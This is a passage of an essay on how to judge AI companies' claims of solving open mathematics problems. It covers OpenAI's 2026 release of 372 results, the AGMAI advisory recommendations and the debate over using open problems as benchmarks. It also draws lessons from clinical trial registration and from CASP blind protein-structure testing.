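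To credit the model with a discovery, readers also need to know what was already in the literature. The write-ups make this harder. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invite volunteers to improve the write-ups because they "can be difficult to understand and can have incomplete citations". A missing citation doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it can make an old idea look new.

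### What the late count made possible

Knowing the number of attempts lets readers estimate the cost of a success. Leech and colleagues put three hours of ChatGPT Pro at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each of the 372 results cost as much on average as nearly 11 attempts, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000. A full solution cost as much as about 17 attempts, or $1,700 to $17,000. Failures may well have cost more, since a model that finds a proof can stop early. Even so, these estimates give a mathematics department a much better idea of what it would spend than the cost of the successes alone.

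The disclosure also counts in OpenAI's favour, because giving the total meant admitting that its model had produced nothing the company considered worth releasing on about 3,600 problems. A company that wanted only to impress people could have stayed silent, as OpenAI had in August.

Lists that OpenAI didn't write also give readers some help. Leech and colleagues report that the release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models on a website called Proof Atlas. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate. If the ranking was complete before the release, OpenAI couldn't have shaped it to suit its results, so it works a little like a registered list. Nobody outside the company knows whether the model tried all 500, but if it tried fewer, its success rate on those it tried was higher.

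Specialists keep similar lists in their heads. After looking through the group theory results, Xiaolei Wu said in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that "these were almost all the major open problems in my field". Wu also noticed that one famous problem, the Whitehead conjecture, had not been solved. Specialists had agreed on the importance of these problems over decades, long before OpenAI ran its model. The best reply to the complaint about denominators is that selective reporting can't create solutions to nearly all of a field's major problems. It can make a weak system look strong when there are thousands of obscure problems to choose from, but it has little effect when a field has only a few dozen major problems and most of them have been solved.

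The reply works only for fields like Wu's, where results are so dense that an expert can see what is missing. Elsewhere, readers have to rely on the overall rate.

### What it could not supply

In its announcement, OpenAI didn't list the 4,000 problems or explain how it chose them. Henry Wilton, another contributor to the collection of reactions, complained on 8 October that OpenAI hadn't shared how it selected the problems or how often the model failed. OpenAI had already given the number of problems attempted, which partly addresses the complaint about failures but not the one about selection.

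How OpenAI chose the problems could change what the 9.3% means. If it copied every problem from a set of published lists, the figure is a fair estimate for problems of that kind. If it instead started with 20,000 problems, asked a cheaper model which ones looked tractable, and kept the 4,000 most promising, the same 372 results would be only 1.9% of the problems it considered. The figure would understate what the model can do on a typical open question if OpenAI picked only the hardest and most famous problems. Leech and colleagues call the 4,000 "major open problems", but a reader without the list can't judge how many of them are major.

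The count also doesn't show how many times the model tried each problem. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That statement describes only the successful run, so it is compatible with one attempt per problem, which would make 9.3% a pass@1 rate, and with five attempts, each by one agent with one prompt, which would make it pass@5. OpenAI also says that the result on the weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure, so the model obtained at least one of the 372 results under different conditions.

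OpenAI also set its own bar for success. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Mathematicians often attack a famous problem, fail, and publish the special case they could prove. This is fine as research, but scoring a test this way lets the solver choose the target after the attempt. About 100 of the 372 results are special cases, and roughly another 10% are neither full solutions nor special cases. An independent panel might have accepted all of them or rejected half. The reviewers for *OpenProblemBench* disagreed widely over a similar judgement.

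OpenAI also decided when to stop. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is dated 18 September and others in the collection are dated as late as 7 October, so the results accumulated over weeks. With 4,000 problems, choosing the release date would probably have little effect on the overall rate, but it could easily affect whether a spectacular result is included.

For most of the papers, outsiders can't reconstruct the process either. OpenAI published prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten proofs, under 3% of the 372 problems. It had not released the model, so mathematicians couldn't run it on the other problems.

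When OpenAI released its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other results on 26 October, it described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The comparison is helpful, though perhaps not in the way the company meant, because scientists who share raw data normally explain how they collected it. Measurements are hard to interpret if nobody knows which ones the researchers threw away.

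### Which claims survive

Claims about mathematics don't need registration. If the proof is correct, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, whatever OpenAI did beforehand. Nor is registration needed to show that an AI system can solve problems of great interest to specialists. A few of the 372 results would be enough to establish that, and more than 150 have machine-checked proofs.

An existence claim becomes harder to check as it gains conditions. "An AI system proved this theorem" is a claim about both the theorem and who or what proved it. Adding "alone, from one prompt, in three hours" makes it a claim about the process too, and a Lean certificate is no evidence for any of those conditions. Even registration wouldn't be enough to verify them without full logs or a run by outsiders.

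Claims about rates aren't useful without registration. OpenAI's figures show that the company reported some kind of progress on about 9% of the problems it chose to count, but a reader can infer little from that about any other problems. OpenAI could still publish the missing list and rules, and that would be well worth doing, but nobody could be sure it had settled on them before seeing the results. A dated record would have removed that doubt with very little effort.

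The same goes for claims of improvement. The figures of 2%, 45% and 9% come from a rumour, an announcement whose problems are unclear, and a count without a list, so they can't show whether OpenAI's models got better between August and October. The theorems suggest that they did, since the October release contains more results and several that are more famous.

For working mathematicians, a model's success rate is often the more practical question. Wu had asked ChatGPT many times to settle a famous question in group theory, whether Thompson's group F is amenable. Then OpenAI's internal model answered it, and Wu guessed that the earlier attempts had lacked the newest model or enough computation. The answer is now available to everyone, but it does little to help Wu decide whether to spend a month's budget on the next problem. The roughly 3,600 failures would help more, particularly if they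 had something in common.

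## The case for disclosure, and for not using open problems as tests

Wu could learn from OpenAI's roughly 3,600 failures even though nobody registered the problems beforehand. A mathematician in Wu's position mainly needs records of which problems the model tried, with what prompts, for how long and at what cost. The mathematicians who advise AI companies have concentrated on getting such records published afterward. Others object to using open problems as tests at all, however carefully anyone reports the results.

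### The advisory group

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes problem. The same day, nine senior academics, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, introduced themselves as the group's members in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group, known as AGMAI, is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release those results.

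OpenAI had approached some of the nine about joining an external advisory board. Those approached agreed with the company to form an independent group instead, and invited the others. AGMAI offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, publishes its recommendations and takes no payment. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) adds that members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality terms.

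One member of the group, Gowers, disclosed in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), written a few days before the group appeared, that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of others, but no payment. The group's lack of power is a bigger limitation than these ties. Hairer accepts that companies can ignore its advice or use it for publicity, and that nine people can't represent all mathematicians. Hairer joined anyway, partly because mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain when companies do badly. Jerome Buzzi, commenting on Hairer's post, was unconvinced, arguing that if the companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to help meet them.

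### The recommendations of 29 September

AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated results and received over 600 replies. Eight days after its launch, it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), whose recommendations "a clear plurality" of respondents supported. A plurality can be less than half, and people chose whether to answer the open survey, so the replies are a weak guide to what mathematicians in general think.

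The group began by asking AI companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models" that other scientists can't use. Its remaining advice is for companies that carry on regardless. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should do several things when it releases the result:

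- For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The group also encourages companies to release the original output, before anyone tidied it up.
- Explain how AI came to be used on that problem. If there are many results, publish a document that explains how the company chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the models failed to solve.
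- Provide a computer-checkable proof where possible, and say clearly how much of the paper it covers.
- Search the literature for related ideas, cite them, and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of a normal paper.
- Deposit the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls and that records every later change.

The group also wants companies to pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing non-profit institutions that would decide how to spend the money.

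A week later OpenAI released its 372 results. It said it had drawn on the group's advice, but it followed only some of the recommendations.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on closed models | Declined, and said it would continue |
| The model's name | Called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Prompts and a reasoning summary for each result | Published them for ten proofs |
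| Time and cost for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed on | Gave the number attempted, without a list |
| How it chose the problems | Did not explain this in its announcement |
| Computer-checkable proofs where possible | Supplied complete ones for 42% of the results and promised more |
| Citations and readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases |
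| A repository outside any AI company's control | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revisions, while looking at alternatives |
| Money for human understanding | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The advice may well have made a difference, since OpenAI hadn't given the number of attempts for its August results.

### Records or commitments

A company can publish records of a discovery it didn't expect to make, but it can preregister only the tests it has thought of. This matters when models improve quickly. OpenAI said in September that the pace of progress had surprised its own mathematicians, so any list of test problems they had drawn up in August might have been badly out of date within weeks. Records are also useful to people who don't care about success rates. A prompt that worked may help a mathematician with a different problem, and a summary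 of the model's reasoning may show where an idea came from.

Access to the model would be better still, since mathematicians could then try it on their own problems and count the failures, but they often have to wait. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, complained to Scientific American that companies keep key details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

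A company that publishes its records afterwards decides what goes into them. AGMAI's phrase "of comparable difficulty" could let it omit a failed problem on the grounds that the problem was harder than the ones its model solved, and the failure itself would seem to support that judgement. A registered list would expose the omission. Good records and access are probably worth more than registration to a mathematician deciding how to use a model, but records alone aren't enough to judge a company's claimed success rate, because readers can't tell whether they are complete.

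AGMAI's request to stop testing on closed models would also rule out some careful tests, such as Adamczewski and Bloom's test of the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra. If companies honoured the request, outsiders could repeat any test a company reported, but companies would have to release models without knowing how good they were at research mathematics. That would be risky if the same ability helped people break ciphers.

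OpenAI defended its testing as a way to develop better tools for scientists and said it was working to release the model responsibly. The day after the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) accused the company of ignoring the "central premise" of the group's position and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The association called the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power".

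### Problem solving as a proxy for understanding

Some mathematicians object to companies using open problems to test AI at all, and better records would not satisfy them. On 11 September 2026, after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao and Hairer, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they consider the companies' use of such problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community".

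The argument against using open problems as tests depends on why mathematicians valued solutions. The solution to a famous problem almost always contained a new idea. Other mathematicians discussed and simplified it, often for years, until students could learn it from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore a good observable proxy for understanding, which was what people really cared about. AI weakens the connection because it can produce a proof that nobody understands. If companies compete to solve as many famous problems as possible, the number of solutions can rise quickly while understanding hardly grows.

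The medallists also fear that the race does direct damage. Companies rush to announce solutions without properly explaining the new methods or citing the earlier work they rely on. Mathematicians often give students problems to develop their skills, and a student can learn a lot from a problem without solving it. AI-generated ideas need mathematicians who are willing to develop and teach them. Without those people, the medallists warn, mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground".

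The declaration contains no measurements of this damage, and it appeared only a few months after AI systems began solving major problems. Hairer reported nearly 8,000 endorsements by 22 September, which is evidence that many mathematicians share the worry but not that it is justified.

A well-run test could prevent some of the harms by requiring proper citations and allowing time for a readable paper. It couldn't give students back the open problems a model had solved, but how many they lose depends on the test. A registered list of 40 open problems puts at most 40 at risk, compared with about 4,000 in OpenAI's October exercise. First Proof puts none at risk, because its problems already have solutions. The medallists' argument is therefore much stronger against attempts to solve as many open problems as possible than against small blind tests. So Tao could sign the declaration and point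 to First Proof without contradicting himself.

### The reply that people will use a proxy anyway

Some mathematicians doubt that problem solving is only a proxy for understanding. Gowers describes a spectrum between people who solve problems to gain understanding and people who seek understanding to solve problems. He agrees that failed attempts can be valuable. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that made later lessons much easier to follow. But he didn't sign the declaration, partly because it seemed to imply that a large fraction of mathematicians have the wrong attitude to their subject.

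Other critics point out that universities used the same proxy long before AI companies did. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that understanding matters more than results. But departments count papers and citations, and Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and "then blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient at producing it". Pachter (2026) likewise argues in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* that the mathematical community hasn't made understanding its own main goal, since it hasn't taken much care of its students and ideas.

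Neither of them defends AI benchmarks, but their complaint supports a practical argument for fair ones. People who hire mathematicians, fund research or buy AI systems need some evidence of ability, and they will use solved problems if they have nothing better, so someone should make sure that evidence is measured fairly. Companies will keep testing their models on open problems, as OpenAI did after AGMAI asked it to stop. If mathematicians refuse to take part, the companies will choose the problems and score the answers themselves.

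The medallists could answer that a trustworthy scoreboard would make the race worse by giving companies a more valuable prize. This is plausible, and nobody has yet shown which effect is larger. Fair scoring also can't fix the proxy. Even if a registered test established that a model solves 20% of a class of problems, mathematicians might learn almost nothing from the proofs.

One alternative is to reward something closer to understanding. Sanderson (2026), in a guest post on Tao's blog, proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit similar to what mathematicians have traditionally received for proving open problems. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and reached a similar conclusion. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) says the profession must stop placing most value on the first proof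 of a result, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little work. Testers could assess AI systems on explanations too, but they would need human judges because a computer can't check an explanation as it checks a Lean proof. That makes it more important to set the grading rules in advance and not tell the judges whose work they are reading.

### Where the positions part

Registered tests, full records and less racing to solve famous problems are compatible goals. The remaining disagreements are mostly about what would work in practice.

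1. Does registration bind anyone? Its supporters expect a dated public list to shame companies into reporting every outcome. Sceptics can point out that OpenAI publicly welcomed AGMAI's advice and then followed only part of it.
2. Can anyone supply enough problems for blind tests? These tests avoid using up open problems, but they need a steady supply of new questions, and mathematicians have to find the answers first.
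3. Who should choose the problems? A company can favour those that suit its system, and AGMAI asks only that it explain its choice. Outside setters remove that temptation, but they have their own tastes and may want to keep some problems for their students.
4. Can outsiders see the failed attempts? At present they depend on what the company chooses to release.
5. Can public bodies enforce any of this? AGMAI can only advise. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that mathematicians drew up after a workshop in the Netherlands, calls for much more public oversight of the industry and for publicly funded computing, as The Next Web reports. The Harvard CMSA summit preferred partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, with mathematicians guiding them.

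## Does registration work in clinical trials?

Medicine has about two decades of evidence on whether a public commitment changes what people report. In a clinical trial, researchers give volunteers a treatment and measure what happens to them. They name one or two of these measurements, called outcomes, in advance as primary and use them to judge whether the treatment worked. The rest are secondary.

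A company that runs several trials of a drug can publish only those that went well. If a trial's primary outcome shows no benefit, the researchers can switch to another outcome that does. Registration makes both practices easier to detect if someone compares the registry with what was published.

### How registration became compulsory

In 1997 the US Congress passed a law that created a trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The law required researchers to register the design and the primary and secondary outcomes of trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, but many didn't comply. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) describes a series of scandals that followed. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million to settle a lawsuit that accused it of suppressing evidence that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused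 Merck and Pfizer of withholding results that linked painkillers such as Vioxx to heart disease.

Medical journals could refuse to publish a trial, a sanction that the registry lacked. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* reports that since 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has required researchers to register a trial before they enrol the first participant if they want to publish it in a member journal. In principle, researchers who wait for the results before registering cannot publish the trial there.

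The journals' rule had no effect on trials that nobody submitted to a journal. In 2007 the US Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act, which requires the sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last participant's final check-up for the primary outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre explain in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) that sponsors disagreed about which trials the law covered, and that the government did not publish detailed rules until late 2016. The first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

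When a sponsor misses the deadline, the FDA sends a preliminary notice and waits 30 days, then publishes a formal notice and waits another 30, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020). After that it can fine the sponsor up to $10,000 for all the violations together, plus up to $10,000 for each further day. Another year of noncompliance on a single trial could therefore cost about $3.7 million. The FDA also lists action on grant funding among the possible penalties, which could matter more to a university than a fine.

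### What the regulator saw and what doctors read

Long before the 2007 law, the FDA ran its own registry. A company that wanted to sell a drug had to register every trial it meant to use in its application, along with the exact methods for collecting and analysing the data. It later had to report the results those methods produced and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians reanalysed.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used these files to check the medical literature. They searched for a journal article about each of 74 trials, which included 12,564 patients and tested 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. If they found no article, they asked the manufacturer.

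| The FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published articles, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA counted 38 of 74 (51%) as positive. The drugs also looked more effective in the articles. Turner and colleagues measured effect size, the gap between the average patient on the drug and the average patient on a placebo, in units of the usual spread between patients. It was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, about a third higher.

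The 11 trials in the fourth column are cases of outcome switching. In each, the primary outcome that the company had registered with the FDA showed no significant benefit, and the article highlighted a different result. Nine of the articles left out the disappointing result, and two gave it less prominence.

This comparison is unusually strong evidence because the same companies reported the same trials to two audiences. They gave a full account only to the FDA, which had their plans on file, could demand the raw data and could refuse to approve the drug. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing articles or the journals had rejected them. Either way, the registry protected the FDA's decisions but did little for doctors, who didn't normally see it.

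Some of the missing trials were published, but in a less useful form. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the same 74 trials had no article of their own. Of these, 23 had appeared in papers that combined several trials, and nine had not appeared at all. Only 12% of the combined papers addressed the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo. Two trials, apparently of the antidepressant duloxetine, appeared in 44 and 36 such papers, so a trial can be published many times without readers learning its result.

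Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 3 of 36 negative trials (8%) in the earlier study. Public registration may explain some of the improvement, but attitudes to unpublished trials had also changed, and companies still left about half of the negative trials unpublished or misrepresented their results.

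### The heart trials that stopped showing benefits

Advocates of registration often cite a more dramatic comparison. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. They chose expensive trials because researchers publish nearly all of them, so unpublished failures could hardly distort the comparison. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) from 2000 onwards.

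Their explanation is that earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and then present whichever had improved as the main result. The later trials lend this some support, since 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of them could have announced a success, which isn't far from the rate before 2000.

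But the comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become much more involved in running trials, taking a direct part in nearly 80% of the later ones. Kaplan and Irvin accept that these changes may have mattered and say they can't show cause and effect.

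The start dates raise another doubt. Twelve of the 25 later trials began before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created the registry, so their researchers can't have registered them there before starting. They may still have registered them before seeing any results, and they may also have fixed their primary outcomes in private plans, as some of the earlier researchers presumably did.

Two rival explanations look weak. Tougher comparisons aren't responsible, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. A change in what the trials measured also explains little. The later trials more often counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, whereas many of the earlier ones measured something easier to shift, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery. But by a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, even among trials that counted events like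 deaths and heart attacks, about 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did so afterwards.

The NHLBI figure of 8% is low even for very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. The NHLBI figure comes from only 25 trials on one group of diseases, so it may be partly due to chance. Registration probably contributed to the fall, but nobody knows how much.

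### Switched outcomes in leading journals

By 2015 the journal editors' rule was ten years old, and anyone could compare an article with its registered plan. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) at Oxford set out to do this for every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks. They took the outcomes from a plan dated before the trial began, or from the registry if no such plan was public, and looked for each one in the article. They accepted any change that the article disclosed, because researchers can have good reasons for one.

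Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 outcomes that the researchers hadn't planned and didn't identify as additions, more than five per trial.

The team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials, stating only the facts of the discrepancy and not commenting on anyone's motives.

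| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

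Articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported primary outcomes almost perfectly but left out just over half of the planned secondary ones. The journal rejected all 20 letters. Its editors replied that interested readers could compare the article with the plan themselves, which Goldacre and colleagues had found took one to seven hours per trial. The editors also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the articles included many unplanned ones. Editors at the *Journal of the American Medical Association* considered errors in a registry entry the responsibility of the people who run the registry.

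The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* made the better argument that researchers can't design a trial perfectly at the outset, and that a planned outcome sometimes turns out to be a poor one. They wrote that advance planning is important, but "it is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to let researchers change outcomes, as long as they disclose the changes. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own plan at the end of the project and disclosed both in one short passage.

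The project counted departures from plans without judging whether they misled anyone. Many may have been harmless, and *Annals* reviewed some of its trials and found nothing that would change their interpretation. But other research suggests that switching outcomes often works in researchers' favour. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, where the typical study found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in 31% of trials. Eight of those studies also checked the direction of the changes, and in half of the trials the switch favoured a statistically significant result.

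So the editors enforced the requirement that was easy to check, that a registration existed, but largely neglected whether the article matched it. Even the registration requirement isn't always met. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance.

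### Results that never arrive

Under a 2007 American law, sponsors can be fined $10,000 a day for failing to post clinical trial results on time. DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole American trial registry in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%). Including late results, they had posted results for 2,686 (63.8%), leaving 1,523 trials with no results posted. The share of trials that met the deadline had stopped improving in July 2018, a few months after the first results fell due.

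The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for drug and device companies as for universities and similar sponsors. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few. Concealment can't be the whole explanation, since a government agency has no commercial reason to hide results. Many sponsors probably had nobody assigned to file results. DeVito and colleagues also pointed to the apparent lack of any enforcement.

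The latest American figure is only a little better. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of trials that the law very probably covers have no results on the registry, compared with 36.2% in DeVito and colleagues' study. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of trial, and the law firm King & Spalding points out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the agency didn't disclose which period it had examined. European sponsors have a similar duty and post 48% of results by the legal deadline, according to Pkhakadze's *Key Finding* (2026). The European regulator is introducing new enforcement measures.

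On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It has rarely gone further. By July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed eight formal notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. The agency sent two more notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). A sponsor that ignores the deadline therefore runs very little risk of a penalty.

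The public registry still let a few researchers in Oxford work out how many trial results were missing and whose they were, which the law's enforcers have not done. The university's Bennett Institute now does this continuously on a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which ranks sponsors by name and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. Before registration, Turner and colleagues needed government files to identify missing results for 12 drugs.

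### Accepting a study before its results exist

Psychologists have tried a stricter arrangement called a Registered Report, in which researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect any data. Reviewers can demand changes to the plan. Once the journal accepts the plan, it guarantees to publish the study, so the researchers gain nothing by hiding a failure or switching outcomes.

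*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Chance can't explain the difference, since the exact 95% interval for the Registered Reports is about 32% to 56%. Scheel and colleagues cautiously suggest that Registered Reports suffer less from unpublished failures and false positives.

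Riskier hypotheses may still account for part of the gap, since researchers chose which format to use. But in *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel gives a separate reason to distrust the 96%. Psychology experiments tend to be small, so they often miss real effects. If a typical experiment has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, then even psychologists whose hypotheses were all true would get positive results only about half the time, so a rate of 96% is hard to reach without some kind of selection.

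O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, noted that there was still relatively little evidence on whether Registered Reports work as intended. O'Mahony therefore matched them closely with ordinary papers, which should remove some of the differences between the groups.

### What AI testers could copy

Registration has worked best where someone could withhold what researchers wanted, as the FDA could with approval and journals could with publication. The FDA also read the plan and checked the results against it, while most journals only asked for a registration number. A registry for AI tests would need both a gatekeeper and someone to check results against plans. AI companies don't depend on journals, so the gatekeeper would have to control something else they want, such as a contract, a place in a respected ranking or, if the law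 allowed it, permission to sell.

Checking results against the registered plan should be easier for AI than for medicine. Goldacre and colleagues had to search long articles for outcomes that the researchers might have described in different words, and for one trial they found three conflicting lists of planned outcomes from the same period. If a company registers 40 problems and one scoring rule in machine-readable form, anyone can compare the results with the plan in minutes. The deadline for reporting results would have to be much shorter than in medicine, though, because a year-old AI model may already be obsolete, whereas a drug is still the same molecule a year after its trial.

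The US government's own record suggests that companies that break their promises to report results may not be dishonest. An AI company might run a registered test, find the results dull and move its staff to something else without reporting them. An independent group could at least make the missing results known by naming those who report late, as the Bennett Institute does, but the American experience gives little reason to expect that embarrassment alone would get the results reported.

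### A trial is hard to rehearse

The comparison with medicine does not hold for the period before registration. Even a small clinical trial needs doctors, patients and months of follow-up, so many people outside the company know about it. An AI company can rehearse its test in private and at little cost, leaving a record only in its own logs.

Rehearsal would also help an AI company more than a drug company. If a drug does well in a small private trial through luck, the company still has to recruit new patients for the registered trial, and the good result probably won't repeat. An AI company avoids this check if it registers problems that its model has already solved.

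The medical editors' rule doesn't transfer directly to AI. The editors could define "in advance" as before the first participant enrols, a moment that hospitals and patients can confirm. The date on an AI registration proves only that the plan came before the official run, and developers could already have run the system privately on the same problems. Using new problems from an outside setter would rule that out.

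## How blind testing works in protein structure prediction

Every two years since 1994, biologists have run the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which challenges teams to predict the shapes of proteins, using new problems that come from outside the teams. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can easily find the order of the amino acids, known as the sequence, but working out the shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers have tried for decades to calculate it from the sequence.

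A developer who tests a program on proteins with published shapes can tune it, knowingly or not, until it gives the right answers. CASP prevents this by testing programs on proteins whose shapes nobody has published yet. Rivals and sceptics have accepted its results, even when the winning company had not yet fully explained its method.

### How a round works

The problems, called targets, come from laboratories that have recently worked out a structure or are about to. They give CASP the sequence and keep the structure secret until the predictions are in. CASP asks them to leave it out of papers, preprints, conference materials and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures. This is a small favour, since it only delays publication. Laboratories can offer a structure by ticking a box when they deposit it in the archive, according to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, and the organisers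 invite them to co-author a paper about the targets. CASP obtained 1,300 targets this way in its first sixteen rounds. For the 2024 round, *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports 103 structures offered by 56 groups in 15 countries.

CASP's *Registration Instructions* divide entrants into two classes. Human teams can combine expert judgement with any software and usually have two weeks for each target. Automatic servers must return a prediction within 72 hours without human intervention. CASP can therefore measure how much the experts contributed, which Tao complained was missing from AI results in mathematics.

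Each team can submit up to five predictions per target and marks one as its first choice. Partway through the 2026 round, CASP had received 25,945 submissions, of which 5,668 were first choices. Assessors can compare teams on their first choices or on the best of their five, much like pass@1 and pass@5. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the groups with the best predictions in 2024 had a smaller lead when only first choices counted, because they were no better than their rivals at picking out the best of their own predictions.

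CASP also normally limits the same people to one human team and one server, and anyone who wants to register more has to explain how the methods differ. Without this rule, a company could enter many variants and publicise only the best, as Meta did with Llama 4.

Independent scientists then score the predictions without knowing who made them. CASP (2026) bars assessors from competing in the category they judge. It publishes all the predictions and scores, so a team can't hide its failures. It offers conference talks only to teams that submit a description of their method.

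The targets are proteins that researchers wanted to study and whose structures they managed to solve at about the right time, so they are not a random sample of the proteins in nature. A high score supports a claim about how often a program succeeds on proteins like these, but it may overstate how well the program does on proteins that laboratories find harder to work with.

### How the main score works

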